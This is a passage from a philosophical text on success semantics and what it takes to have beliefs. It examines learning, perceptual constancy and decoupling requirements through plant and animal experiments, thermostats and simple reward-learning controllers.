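Success semantics assigns the same content to the states of Ramsey's chicken and of a chick hatched with the same aversion. On Dretske's account, only Ramsey's chicken acts on what its state means. The learning requirement therefore adds something to success semantics, and we need a reason to accept it besides the fact that it gives the verdicts we want.

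The learning requirement does not give all of those verdicts anyway. Suppose a thermostat's metal strip is weakly connected to a furnace, a garage door and a doorbell, and a chip strengthens whichever connection brings the room closer to 20 °C. The strip will soon run the furnace when the room is cold, although nobody chose that connection. The chip strengthened it because the strip's shape indicates cold, so this thermostat meets Dretske's conditions for believing that the room is cold. An engineer chose the chip and its goal, but that does not disqualify the thermostat, just as the rat is not disqualified because natural selection gave it its ability to learn and its liking for food.

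### Can a pea plant learn?

If believers have to learn, we can find out by experiment how far belief might extend. The best-known evidence that plants learn comes from *Learning by Association in Plants*, by Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016). They grew 45 pea seedlings in the dark, each at the foot of a Y-shaped pipe. In three sessions a day for three days, a fan blew into one arm of the pipe, and an hour later a blue light came on for an hour. For some seedlings the light was always in the same arm as the fan, and for others it was always in the opposite arm. The light moved between the left and right arms from session to session, so only the fan predicted where the light would be.

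By the fourth day the seedlings were close to the fork. The researchers left 19 of them undisturbed and gave the other 26 the fan without the light. They placed the fan so that, based on each seedling's training, it predicted light in the arm opposite the last light. All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew towards the last light, as peas normally do. Of the seedlings given the fan, 62% of those trained with the fan and light in the same arm grew towards the fan, and 69% of those trained with the two in opposite arms grew away from it.

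Those percentages correspond to 8 and 9 seedlings out of 13, so 17 of 26 grew where the fan predicted light. Tossing a coin for each seedling would produce a result at least that good about one time in twelve. The experiment is impressive because every undisturbed seedling grew the other way. However, if the fan merely disrupted growth towards the last light, the seedlings would have grown into either arm more or less at random, and the result would have looked similar.

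A second experiment with 83 seedlings suggested that the time of day matters. Most seedlings trained and tested in the warm "daytime" part of their cycle grew towards the fan, compared with 47% and 20% in two groups whose cycles were out of step with the sessions. Gagliano and colleagues took this to mean that peas learn only when light would normally be available. But shifting the cycle also weakened or removed the untrained tendency to grow towards the last light, so it may have affected growth in general.

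Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the first experiment with larger groups. An observer who had no other part in the study scored the plants in random order, whereas in the original study the two experimenters had scored them. The comparisons were as follows:

| Training | Seedlings with the fan on test day | Undisturbed seedlings | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
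|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and light in the same arm | 61 | 60 | 0.34 |
| Fan and light in opposite arms | 42 | 40 | 0.39 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, so the fan had no clear effect. But Markel also failed to reproduce the original behaviour of the undisturbed seedlings, which this time showed only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light. If seedlings scatter even when undisturbed, it is hard to tell whether a fan has changed their direction. Markel used a different variety of pea, because the original was unavailable, and had to exclude about 40% of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly.

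Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, replied that Markel's protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, compared the two set-ups and argued that their differences could not explain the failure to replicate. Reviewers also disagree. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* presents the original result as showing that peas form associations. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of earlier plant studies, mostly from the 1960s, which found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results. Segundo Ortin and Calvo include learning and memory in their case against Adams, who holds that plants and bacteria respond only in hardwired ways.

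One small positive result and a larger failed replication are a poor basis for concluding that peas learn associations, let alone that they have beliefs. But the replication's baseline was so noisy that its failure does not show that peas cannot learn.

### Learning in a single cell

The evidence for simpler kinds of learning is much better, even in single cells. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, contracts when something jolts it. If the jolts come about once a minute, it contracts less and less often. This weakening of the response to a repeated stimulus is called habituation.

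*Stentor* can also vary how it avoids things. In the early 1900s, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings released a stream of irritating particles near its mouth. The cell would bend away, then reverse the beating of its hair-like cilia to push the particles off, then contract into its tube. If the particles were still there each time it stretched out again, it eventually let go of the surface and swam away. In 2019, Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena used tiny plastic beads to confirm that *Stentor* tends to go through these responses in order. The cell seems to respond to the failure of its earlier attempts, but the sequence may well be innate, with prolonged irritation moving the cell from one step to the next. In that case, the cell has not learned what any of these actions achieves.

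Whether single cells can form associations is less certain. In the 1950s, Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire into dishes of *Paramecium*, sometimes after coating it with the bacteria that the cells eat. Afterwards, more cells gathered on a clean wire in these dishes than in dishes without the training. Critics suspected that bacteria left in the water had attracted the cells, and most biologists concluded that single cells cannot learn associations. Samuel Gershman and colleagues reassessed this work in 2021 and argued that the criticisms were weaker than they had seemed and that the question should be reopened. A single cell might therefore meet a requirement of associative learning, but establishing this would take new experiments.

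### What would the believer have to learn?

Habituation does not meet Dretske's requirement, because repetition changes the connection between a state and a movement regardless of what the state indicates. A *Stentor* that has stopped contracting has not found out that the jolts are harmless. A bacterium whose receptors adjust to a steady level of food has not learned anything in Dretske's sense either, since the same state still causes the same movement.

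Association comes closer, as when Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that regularly came before food. What the dog's inner state indicates explains why that state now causes salivation, since the sound would have had no such effect if it had not predicted food. Lockery and Stich therefore treat this "classical" conditioning as a case of representation on Dretske's theory. But the dog gets the food whether or not it salivates, so the success of its response has no influence on what it learns. Classical conditioning also mostly attaches new signals to responses that the animal already makes to the reward.

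In operant conditioning, by contrast, the reward depends on what the animal does. The rat that presses a lever learns this way, and so did Ramsey's chicken if it had to eat the caterpillars to get sick. Such learning fits success semantics best, because the success of earlier actions shapes later ones. Whyte's account of basic desires already refers to this kind of reinforcement.

Butlin also thinks that learning has to respond to results, though he is asking what makes something an agent rather than a believer. His example is AlexNet, a program that engineers trained to label images by giving it the correct label after each attempt. Some pattern of activity inside it comes to indicate pandas, and training connects that pattern to the answer "panda" because the pattern indicates pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, even though Dretske wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial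 could be genuinely intelligent, arguing that intelligence has to be a product of learning. Butlin denies that AlexNet is an agent, because its answers don't affect which image it receives next and it pursues no goal. He requires learning that is sensitive to how an output changes the system's later situation, and so to whether the output leads to reward over a series of steps.

This excludes AlexNet and probably the pea, whose growth towards the fan never brought it any light during training. The thermostat that wires itself can still pass if it learns over a series of steps how its heating affects the room. Butlin points out that a system can also learn from results without representing them. One method averages the total reward that followed each action in each situation and favours the actions with the best averages, but never works out what those actions lead to. A rat that learned in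 this way would press the lever because reward had followed pressing. We usually mean more than this when we say that a rat believes pressing will bring food.

### Are there innate beliefs?

A strict learning requirement seems to exclude any belief that a creature is born with. In 1986, Dretske's response to the puzzle about magnetic bacteria went further by denying definite content to any creature that could not learn new ways of detecting the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this appears to deny content to innate perceptual systems. Some psychologists, including Susan Carey, also think that people are born with certain core concepts. By 1988, Dretske seems to have dropped the learning requirement for content in general but kept it for content that explains behaviour. On this view, a newborn's innate states can represent things, but what they represent does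 not explain what the newborn does.

A theory that requires beliefs to be learned is in an awkward position, because it implies that innate expectations are not beliefs. Suppose an infant expects hidden objects to still exist, and reaches under a cloth for a toy. The expectation seems to explain the reaching in the same way whether the infant was born with it or learned it at three months.

Many adult beliefs also don't fit the pattern of the rat and the lever. The woman believes there are cookies in the cupboard because she saw the packet there this morning. No series of rewards connected this belief to walking to the cupboard, and tonight it may lead her to move the packet to a higher shelf for the first time. Dretske could reply that she built the belief out of concepts she learned earlier, but he would then have to explain how those concepts combine. Lockery and Stich conclude that his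 theory is a poor model of human thought, though it identifies a kind of representation useful in animal psychology.

A weaker requirement is that a believer must have learned something at some time, though not necessarily each of its beliefs. This allows for innate beliefs and for people who can no longer learn after an injury. It still excludes "swampman", an exact replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. The replica would walk, talk and look for cookies just as the original does, but when it forms it has not learned anything. Butlin accepts that it would not at first be an agent. Success semantics gives no reason to agree, because the replica's states already combine to produce actions that succeed under definite conditions.

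A different requirement is that experience can change the state, whatever its origin. If the chick that hatched with an aversion to caterpillars tastes a few harmless ones and starts to eat them, it seems a better candidate for belief than a chicken that learned the aversion and could never lose it. The requirement would also explain why learning seemed relevant, since a creature that has learned something has usually shown that experience can change its states. But the thermostat that wires itself would again qualify, so this cannot be sufficient for belief.

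## Must a believer recognise the same thing through different cues?

Several philosophers hold that an inner state represents something only if the system can recognise that thing through different stimuli. A person can recognise a cup in sunlight or shade, from above or from the side. The thermostat that wires itself can learn, but it detects room temperature only through a single strip of metal. These philosophers propose the requirement as a cut-off for representation, so applying it to belief would need a further argument.

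### A grey cup in uneven light

Cohen, in *Perceptual Constancy*, describes a coffee cup made of a single material, with part of it in shadow. Much less light reaches the eye from the shaded part, yet the cup looks the same colour all over. Suppose that the cup is grey and reflects 40% of the light that falls on it, and that 1,000 units of light fall on the bright side and 250 on the shaded side. The eye receives only the product of two numbers:

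light reaching the eye = light falling on the surface × share of it that the surface reflects

The bright side therefore sends the eye 400 units and the shaded side 100. But a white object in dim light can send the eye as much light as a grey object in bright light, as Balthazar points out in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*. For example, 100 units could come from a white surface that reflects 80% of 125 units, or from a nearly black one that reflects 10% of 1,000.

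According to the leading approach, the visual system solves this problem by estimating how much light falls on each part of the scene and allowing for it. Dividing 400 by 1,000 gives 0.4, and so does dividing 100 by 250, so both sides of the cup look the same grey. In *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, Ganson, Bronner and Kerr describe one theory on which the system fixes particular shades by treating the brightest surface in view as white. This rule produces illusions when the brightest surface is not white.

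A process like this is a constancy mechanism, which keeps an inner state the same when its external cause stays the same but the stimuli reaching the senses vary. Other constancy mechanisms deal with size and shape. In Peter Schulte's example, a 1 cm tall object takes up 2° of a toad's view from far away and 32° up close, but it activates the same prey-detecting cells in the toad's brain.

Part of the experience changes, because anyone looking at the cup can also see where the shadow begins. Cohen describes a 1986 experiment in which people adjusted a patch under one light to match a patch under another. They made large changes when asked to match hue and saturation, but very small ones when asked to make the patches look as if they were cut from the same piece of paper. The cut-off therefore has to apply to the state that registers the cup's colour, not to everything the person sees.

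### Four versions of the cut-off

Kim Sterelny proposed an early version in 1995, in which an animal represents something only if it can detect that thing by more than one cue. Tyler Burge's 2010 version concerns mechanisms like the one for the cup. According to Adams and Maher's *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Burge holds that such mechanisms are necessary and sufficient for perceptual representation because they separate what an object is like from how it affects the perceiver. He also requires a biological function, but denies that fulfilling it is the same as being accurate, since a fast but inaccurate sense can be more useful than a slow but accurate one.

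Schulte added constancy to teleosemantics in 2015 to answer the liberality objection. On his account, biological function determines what a behaviour is for, and constancy excludes states like those of magnetic bacteria.

De Souza Filho's version is the most relevant to success semantics, because it keeps the link with success and adds to it. His "dual proposal" has two conditions:

- Success: the state guides behaviour that has a goal, and the system uses the state as a proxy for the external condition under which the behaviour achieves that goal.
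- Constancy: a constancy mechanism produces the state, so that it stays the same when that condition holds, despite differences in the stimuli.

Unlike Schulte, de Souza Filho leaves open what determines the goal. He argues that combining the two conditions is not arbitrary, because one concerns the state's effects and the other its causes.

### What would have happened anyway

Sterelny's argument for requiring several cues starts from two ways of explaining an event. *Flexible Content* (2005) quotes his example, Australia's victory over England in a series of cricket matches in 1974–75. An "actual-sequence explanation" goes through the matches run by run. In a "robust-process explanation", Australia won because it was much stronger in fast bowling and fielding. Someone who knew only the run-by-run account would miss that if Australia had not won in that way, it would have won in a similar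 way.

Sterelny thinks representations belong in robust-process explanations. Piping plovers are shorebirds that put on a display to lure predators away from their nests. Artiga notes that the display depends on the intruder's distance from the nest, its direction and how threatening it is. An actual-sequence explanation of one display might mention an eagle-like shadow 300 feet away. But the plover would still have displayed if the eagle had come from the other side, or if a fox had come instead, even though the stimuli reaching it would have been different. These cases all involve approaching danger, so the robust-process explanation mentions danger.

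Sterelny concludes that plovers have representations but the ants that carried live pupae to the refuse pile do not. Living Argentine ants have the same chemicals on them as dead ones, but they also produce others that mask these, and workers seem to remove whatever lacks the mask. Some other ants respond to oleic acid, which decaying bodies give off. Chappell (2005), in *What Behaviour is About*, notes that they will also remove bits of paper and live nestmates that have the acid on them, however much a nestmate struggles. Since the removal depends on the chemicals whether or not anything has died, Sterelny mentions only the chemicals in his robust-process explanation.

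De Souza Filho argues that constancy gives explanations three kinds of power. Suppose an animal has fled from hawks in different lights and at different angles. If it represents hawks, one explanation covers all these escapes (general power), implies that the animal will flee from the next hawk even at a new angle (predictive power), and implies that it would have fled if the last hawk had come from the other side (counterfactual power). An explanation in terms of one stimulus covers only cases in which that stimulus occurs. De Souza Filho adds that listing all the stimuli and what each one causes would not show what the cases have in common.

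These advantages seem to be a single advantage applied to actual, future and merely possible cases. A representation is also probably not the only thing that can provide it. If a shared result can unite different behaviours without a representation, as de Souza Filho accepts, then a shared source such as a hawk can presumably unite different stimuli in the same way. A better argument would start from false alarms. If the animal also flees from a plastic bag and a model plane, no hawk unites these cases with the others, but we can still say that the animal took each object for a hawk. Burge could reply that the biological function of the animal's state unites the cases, which would lead back to Artiga's question of whether the two explanations compete.

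### Which systems pass?

De Souza Filho excludes antidiuretic hormone because only one stimulus, highly concentrated blood, triggers its release. He excludes paramecia and magnetic bacteria on the same grounds. Vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and pythons, pass because they give the eagle call when they see an eagle from different positions, distances and angles. Honeybees also pass, because they can still recognise a source of nectar when the colour or shape of the flowers changes.

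The verdict on honeybees stretches the notion of constancy. The cup stays grey while the light on it changes, but the flowers themselves change colour, and the bees learn that the new colour also signals nectar. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* treats constancy mechanisms as a special case of an arrangement that Fred Dretske described in 1986, in which several different stimuli lead to the same inner state. This arrangement can involve more than one sense, as in a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound.

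On such a broad reading, some simple systems pass too. Two touches on any of a flytrap's trigger hairs will close it, so many patterns of touch produce the same rise in calcium. *E. coli*'s receptors adjust to the background level of food, so the cell can respond in much the same way to an improvement in poor or rich surroundings, although the number of molecules bound to its receptors differs greatly. Ganson and colleagues warn that if any stable response to varying stimuli counts as constancy, taste and the sense of temperature have it as well. For example, a person can still taste the juniper in very slightly diluted gin.

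A narrower reading would require the system to separate factors that the stimulus mixes together, as the visual system separates a cup's colour from the light on it. But this requirement seems to exclude clear cases of perception. When both eyes turn to look at a nearby object, the visual system can use geometry to work out the object's distance from the angles of the eyes alone. Ganson and colleagues point out that this involves neither a constancy mechanism nor any assumption to make up for missing information, although Burge himself treats it as a central example of perception.

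Adams and Maher doubt that variation in the stimulus matters. A sphere produces a round image on the retina from every angle, while a cube's image changes with the angle, yet it would be strange to say that we represent cubes but not spheres. They admit that this is not decisive. Burge could reply that we see spheres with the same mechanism that handles the changing images of cubes, and that having this mechanism is what matters.

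### Might the ant represent the chemical?

Artiga replies to Sterelny that ants and plovers may both represent something and differ only in what they represent. The plover would represent danger, and the ant a nearby chemical. If so, the use of several cues would not meet Artiga's requirement that a cut-off be relevant to whether something is a representation.

This reply suits theories on which a state is about whatever normally causes it, but it is less useful to a success semanticist. Removing an object helps keep the nest healthy if the object is a corpse, but not if it merely carries a certain chemical. So if hygiene is the goal, the success condition is that the object is a corpse.

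Artiga's main reply is that the ants' behaviour also has a robust-process explanation that mentions corpses. If these chemicals had not been a good sign of death, the ants might have evolved to use another sign, such as lack of movement. Some species of ants, bees and termites do seem to use other cues, including touch. Chappell accepts this sort of explanation but attributes the aim of removing corpses to natural selection. The individual ant has no other way to recognise a corpse, so it has no basis for noticing a mistake.

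A defender of the cut-off can add that the ants could use another cue only if they had evolved differently, whereas a plover can switch cues without any evolutionary change. Artiga thinks that this requirement would also exclude innate representations in people. Experiments with five-month-old infants suggest that we are born with a simple representation of spiders, which responds to features such as a small body and curved legs. Like the ants, the infants could have relied on a different cue only if their species had evolved differently.

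The example is a problem for Sterelny's version, but less so for versions that require constancy. An infant who recognises curved legs near and far, or in bright and dim light, presumably uses constancy mechanisms, even if the shape is the only cue. The ant may have no comparable mechanisms for the chemicals it responds to.

### A thermostat with three sensors

Suppose a thermostat has sensors by the door, by the window and on an inside wall, and closes its switch when at least two of them are below 19.5 °C. Four combinations of readings close the switch, since either all three sensors are cold or exactly one is warm. A candle under one sensor, or a draught on one, no longer makes the switch open or close wrongly. The switch therefore stays closed while the room stays cold, even if the readings vary. The goal and the success condition are the same as for an ordinary thermostat. De Souza Filho's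 two conditions, as he words them, imply that this thermostat represents that the room is cold.

A voting rule may count as a constancy mechanism, because it works much like the rule that the brightest surface is white. It relies on the assumption that a local disturbance will not affect two sensors at once, which is usually true, but it fails when somebody puts candles under two of them. One could object that it is not a constancy mechanism, and it is not entirely clear what counts as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, which Schulte co-wrote, describe the analysis in his 2015 article as "rather sketchy" and refer to a fuller one from 2021.

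An engineer could also imitate the case of the cup more closely by adding a light meter. If a temperature sensor in the sun reads 22 °C and the light meter indicates that sunlight adds 4 °C, a chip can subtract the 4 °C and treat the room as 18 °C.

Another objection is that the switch represents only that at least two sensors are cold, but one could equally say that the toad's state represents that one of a long list of images is on its retina. Schulte excludes such contents by preferring the normal cause that is least like a list of alternatives, a rule that Garson considers ad hoc. Garson prefers Dretske's learning requirement, because if an animal can learn new signs of a snake, there is no fixed list of stimuli that its state could represent. A thermostat could also meet this requirement if it started using a fourth sensor after that sensor's readings had matched the others' for a month.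 Success semantics needs neither solution as long as the goal is a warm room, because heating an already warm room does not serve that goal, whatever the sensors register.

De Souza Filho could instead appeal to his explanatory test. The rule that the switch closes when two sensors are cold already covers every combination of readings, including ones that have never occurred, so saying that the thermostat represents the cold adds very little. But then the thermostat meets both of his conditions and fails the test he uses to justify them. He would have to include the mechanism's complexity in the conditions, and complexity comes in degrees.

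### Perception or belief?

Even if we could repair the cut-off, it would separate systems that perceive from those that do not. Burge offers constancy as the mark of perception, and de Souza Filho assumes that the simplest representations are sensory. Frogs, for example, have size constancy, but on Papineau's view they have no integrated system of beliefs and desires.

The states that constancy mechanisms produce also behave differently from beliefs. Two identical grey patches look different if one has a light background and the other a dark one. They still look different after we measure them and come to believe they are the same, so the perceptual state does not change with the belief.

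Beliefs do not need constancy mechanisms either. While the woman is at work, she still believes that there are cookies in the cupboard, though nothing from the cupboard reaches her senses. She would believe this even if her children had eaten them all. She may also believe that there is no largest prime number, a fact that has never affected her senses.

Being open to different kinds of evidence does seem relevant to belief. The woman could learn about the cookies by seeing the packet, hearing it rustle or being told. Another test, which Chappell takes from Colin Allen and Marc Hauser, is whether an animal can learn to give less weight to a sign that has misled it. Ants with a concept of death would have become suspicious of oleic acid after experimenters put it on live nestmates, and would have checked for other signs before removing anything.

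Adams and Maher require something similar even for perception. Our size constancy mechanism often makes us misjudge sizes in predictable ways, and it cannot correct itself. They conclude that it does not produce genuine representations on its own, because a system's errors count as inaccuracies only if the system can respond to them. This seems too strict for perception, since a toad can surely misperceive the size of an insect without being able to find out. The requirement is more reasonable for believers.

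However, the thermostat could also pass this test if its chip ignored any sensor that had disagreed with the other two for a week. *Decoupled Representation* (2005) notes that a system can use many cues to keep track of something and still be tied to particular behaviours. A thermostat with more sensors can still only turn the heating on or off.

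## Must a believer's states be free of any single response?

The woman's belief about the cookies can lead to many different actions, whereas a thermostat's closed switch only runs the heating. Some philosophers use this difference as the cut-off. They call a state "coupled" if it always leads to the same response and "decoupled" if it does not. On their view, only decoupled states are representations, or at least only they are beliefs.

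Philosophers have used the word "decoupled" for at least three properties:

- Use in absence: the state can guide behaviour while the thing it represents is absent.
- Many responses: the state leads to different behaviour in different circumstances.
- Many goals: the state leads to different behaviour depending on what the system wants.

A state can have one of these properties without the others, and they exclude different systems.

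### A snapshot, an eagle and a fruit tree

Use in absence excludes very little if it requires only that a state can occur when what it represents is absent. In the mating season, male sticklebacks attack other fish with red bellies, which are usually rivals. The brain state behind the attack can occur when no red belly is nearby, so, as Artiga points out, it is decoupled in this weak sense. Any other state that can be false is decoupled in the same sense, including a thermostat's closed switch.

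A stricter version requires the system to store the state and use it later. Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* describes how insects and many other animals do this. An animal that finds food near a landmark stores a "snapshot" of how the scene looks from that spot. When it returns, it compares the snapshot with what it sees and moves in whatever direction reduces the difference. The snapshot guides the animal before it reaches the food, but its only use may be to get the animal back there. A state can therefore be useful when what it represents is absent and still have only one use.

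Kim Sterelny's 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World* concentrates on states that can lead to many responses. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle, for example, may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert. Papineau's *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* (2004) discusses an objection that Sterelny credits to Matteo Mameli and Peter Godfrey-Smith. The objection is that the monkey may have separate states for an eagle that is distant, at middle distance or about to strike, each with its own fixed response. Sterelny answers that the representation of an eagle as such still has no response of its own. This is true if the monkey has that general state as well as the specific ones, but the monkey's behaviour alone does not show that it does.

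Papineau prefers to define a decoupled state as one that serves many goals. An animal that sees a fruit tree may shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry. The tree can look the same both times, so the difference in behaviour cannot be explained by a finer distinction between trees. Even so, the animal might be responding to the shadow in one case and the fruit in the other, with no single state serving both goals, much as a frog uses separate visual channels for catching prey and avoiding obstacles.

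This is also the sense of decoupling closest to success semantics. Papineau writes in *Is Representation Rife?* that beliefs have "no effects to call their own". The purpose of a desire for ice cream is to get ice cream, but the belief that there is ice cream in the fridge has no such result to produce. Its purpose is to fit behaviour to the circumstances, whichever desire is active. Whyte's principle seems to concern this sort of state, since it refers to any desire the belief might combine with.

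However, a thermostat with a dial has something similar. If we again treat the dial's position as a desire, the same shape of the metal strip serves a different goal at each setting. A defender of the cut-off could reply that these goals are all temperatures, whereas the tree serves ends as different as food and shade. That is reasonable, but it makes decoupling a matter of degree. The thermostat then has a little of it, and we need to say how much a belief requires.

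### Ants, leaves and independent action

Butlin proposes that a state is a representation if the system that responds to it can act independently of it. Antidiuretic hormone does not qualify, because the kidneys seem entirely passive when it acts on them. Alarm signals between ants do qualify. In some species, an ant that detects certain chemicals rushes towards their source. Its response is always much the same, but it can also run and turn for many other reasons, so it is not passive in the way the kidneys seem to be.

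Butlin argues that having many responses does not guarantee this independence. Silk trees fold their leaves at night, when a substance acts on a joint at the base of each leaf. Suppose the trees could also make a blocker that kept the leaves open despite this substance. The first substance would then have different effects depending on whether the blocker was present, but the joint would be just as passive as before.

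Butlin's solution requires the smallest mechanism that responds to the state to be separate from the smallest one that produces the behaviour, meaning that neither is part of the other. In the ant, whatever detects the alarm chemicals is separate from the system that moves the legs, but in the silk tree, the substance acts on channels that are part of the moving joint. If the mechanisms are separate, we can explain how the system produces the behaviour without mentioning the state. The state then has its own job of making the behaviour happen at the right time.

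This is a good account of how a signal differs from a push, but it may not exclude the thermostat. In a heating system, a relay responds to the thermostat's closed switch, and a burner produces the heat. If a timer can also start the burner to heat the water, the relay and the burner are about as separate as the ant's detector and its legs. The condition also explains little about belief, though Butlin does not offer it as an account of belief. An ant that always rushes towards an alarm signal may represent something, but its response is hardly more flexible than a reflex.

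### Putting two facts together

A state that serves many goals should be useful when a new goal comes along. *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2010) opens with someone planning a haircut. The barber down the road will want to talk about philosophy, and the underground to another barber will be crowded, but it is a nice day for a walk. The person therefore decides to put on suitable shoes, though presumably nobody has ever rewarded them for doing that to get a haircut.

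In *Human Minds*, Papineau looks for a form of this means-end reasoning that other animals lack. On his account, even a simple animal can represent that an action leads to a result. If it is disposed to perform an action when hungry because that action brought food in the past, the disposition represents that the action brings food. But such dispositions do not combine by themselves. Suppose a primate shakes apple trees when hungry and throws apples at predators. If a predator appears when there are no apples on the ground, the primate will not shake a tree, because only hunger triggers the shaking.

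Rats can do better than this. In experiments published in 1988 and 1989, Anthony Dickinson and his colleague Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever for dry food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. Both rewards relieved hunger, but only the solution could relieve thirst. When the rats were later thirsty, they did not at first prefer the chain. But once they had drunk the solution while thirsty, even in a quite different place, they pulled the chain more than they pressed the lever. They had never quenched their thirst by pulling the chain, so they seem to have combined the information that the chain brings the solution with the information that the solution quenches thirst.

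Dickinson concludes that the rats manipulate sentence-like representations. Papineau thinks linked dispositions would be enough. On his account, the rats came to desire the solution for its own sake during training, and to pull the chain when they had that desire. Drinking the solution while thirsty then gave thirst the power to trigger the desire. Papineau still calls this an inference, made by joining two dispositions. On both accounts, what the rats learned about the chain came to serve a goal it had not served in training, so it is decoupled in the sense of serving many goals. The choice between the accounts matters more to philosophers who require a believer's thoughts to recombine freely, as words do in sentences.

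Papineau has also changed his mind about what animals cannot do. In *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition*, Papineau (2001) argued that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have used before, whereas people can learn a new means by observation. But *Human Minds* describes an experiment in which Japanese quail watched other quail either peck at a treadle or step on it. The observers copied what they saw only if it had brought the other bird food. Means-end reasoning therefore does not clearly separate people from other animals, though it does separate the rats from *E. coli*, which cannot use what its chemistry registers about food in a new way.

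### When the reward goes bad

In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson proposed a way to test whether an animal acts on a belief and a desire. Their 1995 paper, *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restates the standard that the action must come from a desire for some result and a belief that the action causes that result, and that the two must combine rationally. An experimenter can therefore change what the animal wants, or what the action does, and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

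In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes a reward unwanted and checks whether the behaviour that earned it drops before any new training. In a 1982 study by the psychologist Christopher Adams, rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets. Adams then gave some of them pellets away from the lever, followed by an injection that made them ill. When these rats returned to the lever, pressing it produced nothing, so they could not learn from pressing that they now disliked the pellets. Among rats that had earned 100 pellets in training, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than those that had not. Among rats that had earned 500, the illness made little difference. With enough practice, pressing seems to have become a habit that no longer depended on wanting the pellets.

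A simple controller shows what this test can detect. Suppose that the controller is always in a cold room, where it can turn on the heating or do nothing. Heating pays 1 and doing nothing pays 0. The controller stores an estimated value for each choice, starting at 0, and picks the higher one, or heating if they are equal. After each choice, it moves that choice's value a tenth of the way towards the payoff:

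new value = old value + 0.1 × (payoff − old value)

The value of heating rises to 0.1 after one heating, 0.19 after two, and 1 − 0.9^20 = 0.878 after twenty. Suppose that warmth then becomes unwelcome, so that each heating brings a reward of −1. The value falls with each further heating, to 0.691, 0.522, 0.369, 0.232, 0.109 and finally −0.002. The controller heats six more times before it stops, because heating is worth more than doing nothing until the sixth.

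The controller fails the devaluation test on the first of those six occasions, because the test allows no new training. If heating brought no reward, like pressing the lever in Adams's test, the value would shrink towards 0 without falling below it, so the controller would never stop heating.

A different controller might store what each choice does separately from what each result is worth. It records that heating makes the room warm and doing nothing leaves it cold, and that warmth is worth 1 and cold 0. If we change the worth of warmth to −1, the controller calculates that heating is now worth −1 and doing nothing 0, so it stops heating at once.

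The two controllers also differ in what they can learn from. Suppose that the controller with separate records learns the worth of warmth by the same slow rule, starting from 0.878, and that the sun occasionally warms the room. After six unpleasantly warm afternoons it would stop heating, even if it had not turned on the heating during that time. The controller that stores only the value of each choice would learn nothing from the sun, because it has no record of what warmth is worth. Dickinson's rats are more like the controller with separate records, since a drink in another place changed what they did with the chain.

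### The cup that ran away

The other way to test for belief is to change what the action does. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry young chicks, one at a time, in a straight alley with a familiar food cup. Whenever a chick moved, a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they only had to walk further than usual to reach it. For the other 20, it moved twice as far, so they drove the cup away by approaching it and could reach it only by walking away and letting it catch up.

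In each group, half of the chicks saw only the cup move, while for the other half everything in view moved with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and a trial counted as a success if it reached the cup within a minute. The success rates were as follows:

| What moved | Cup moved half as far as the chick | Cup moved twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 99% | 35% |
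| Everything in view | 94% | 22% |

On the last day, Hershberger turned off the motor for ten more trials, and every group succeeded at least 96% of the time.

Heyes and Dickinson take results like these as evidence against saying that the chicks approach food because they believe approaching will get it. Hershberger explains the chicks' behaviour as feedback. A chick normally moves to make the food look larger, and the moving cup reversed the effect of its movements. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner by mistake would go wrong in the same way. In a cold room its switch would close, which would cool the room further and keep the switch closed.

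Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that getting food about 30% of the time might be enough to keep up a chick's belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson reply by citing a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. In the experiment, pecking at the signal cancelled the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so the food came again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Getting food without pecking revived the pecking, though it should have weakened any belief that pecking was the way to get food.

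This answer works well for the pigeon but is less certain for the chicks, some of which showed a similar pattern. When only the cup moved, the chicks whose cup moved twice as far first learned to walk to a piece of shiny tape that marked where they would meet the cup. Later they began turning towards the cup too soon and chased it away, so they got worse with practice.

Failing such a test also may not show that a belief is absent. Someone tracing a star while watching their hand in a mirror knows that the image is reversed, but still tends to move the pencil the wrong way at first. One chick, No. 3, succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials, even though everything in view moved twice as far as the chick did. It sidestepped along the alley with its head up, apparently looking at the tape above the cup, and lowered its head to eat when it was level with the tape. If it lowered its head at the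 wrong moment, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did.

Heyes and Dickinson accept that an experimenter can easily miss a belief. Someone who tested the thirsty rats before they had ever drunk the sugar solution while thirsty would have wrongly concluded that their chain-pulling did not depend on what they wanted. Passing a test in an unnatural situation is more informative than failing one. In natural situations, evolution can make a response look rational even if no belief causes it.

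### What do habits show?

People fail the devaluation test too. In a 2011 study, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. Those who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they disliked the stale popcorn. Such habits are harder to produce in a laboratory. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to make people insensitive to devaluation by training them for longer.

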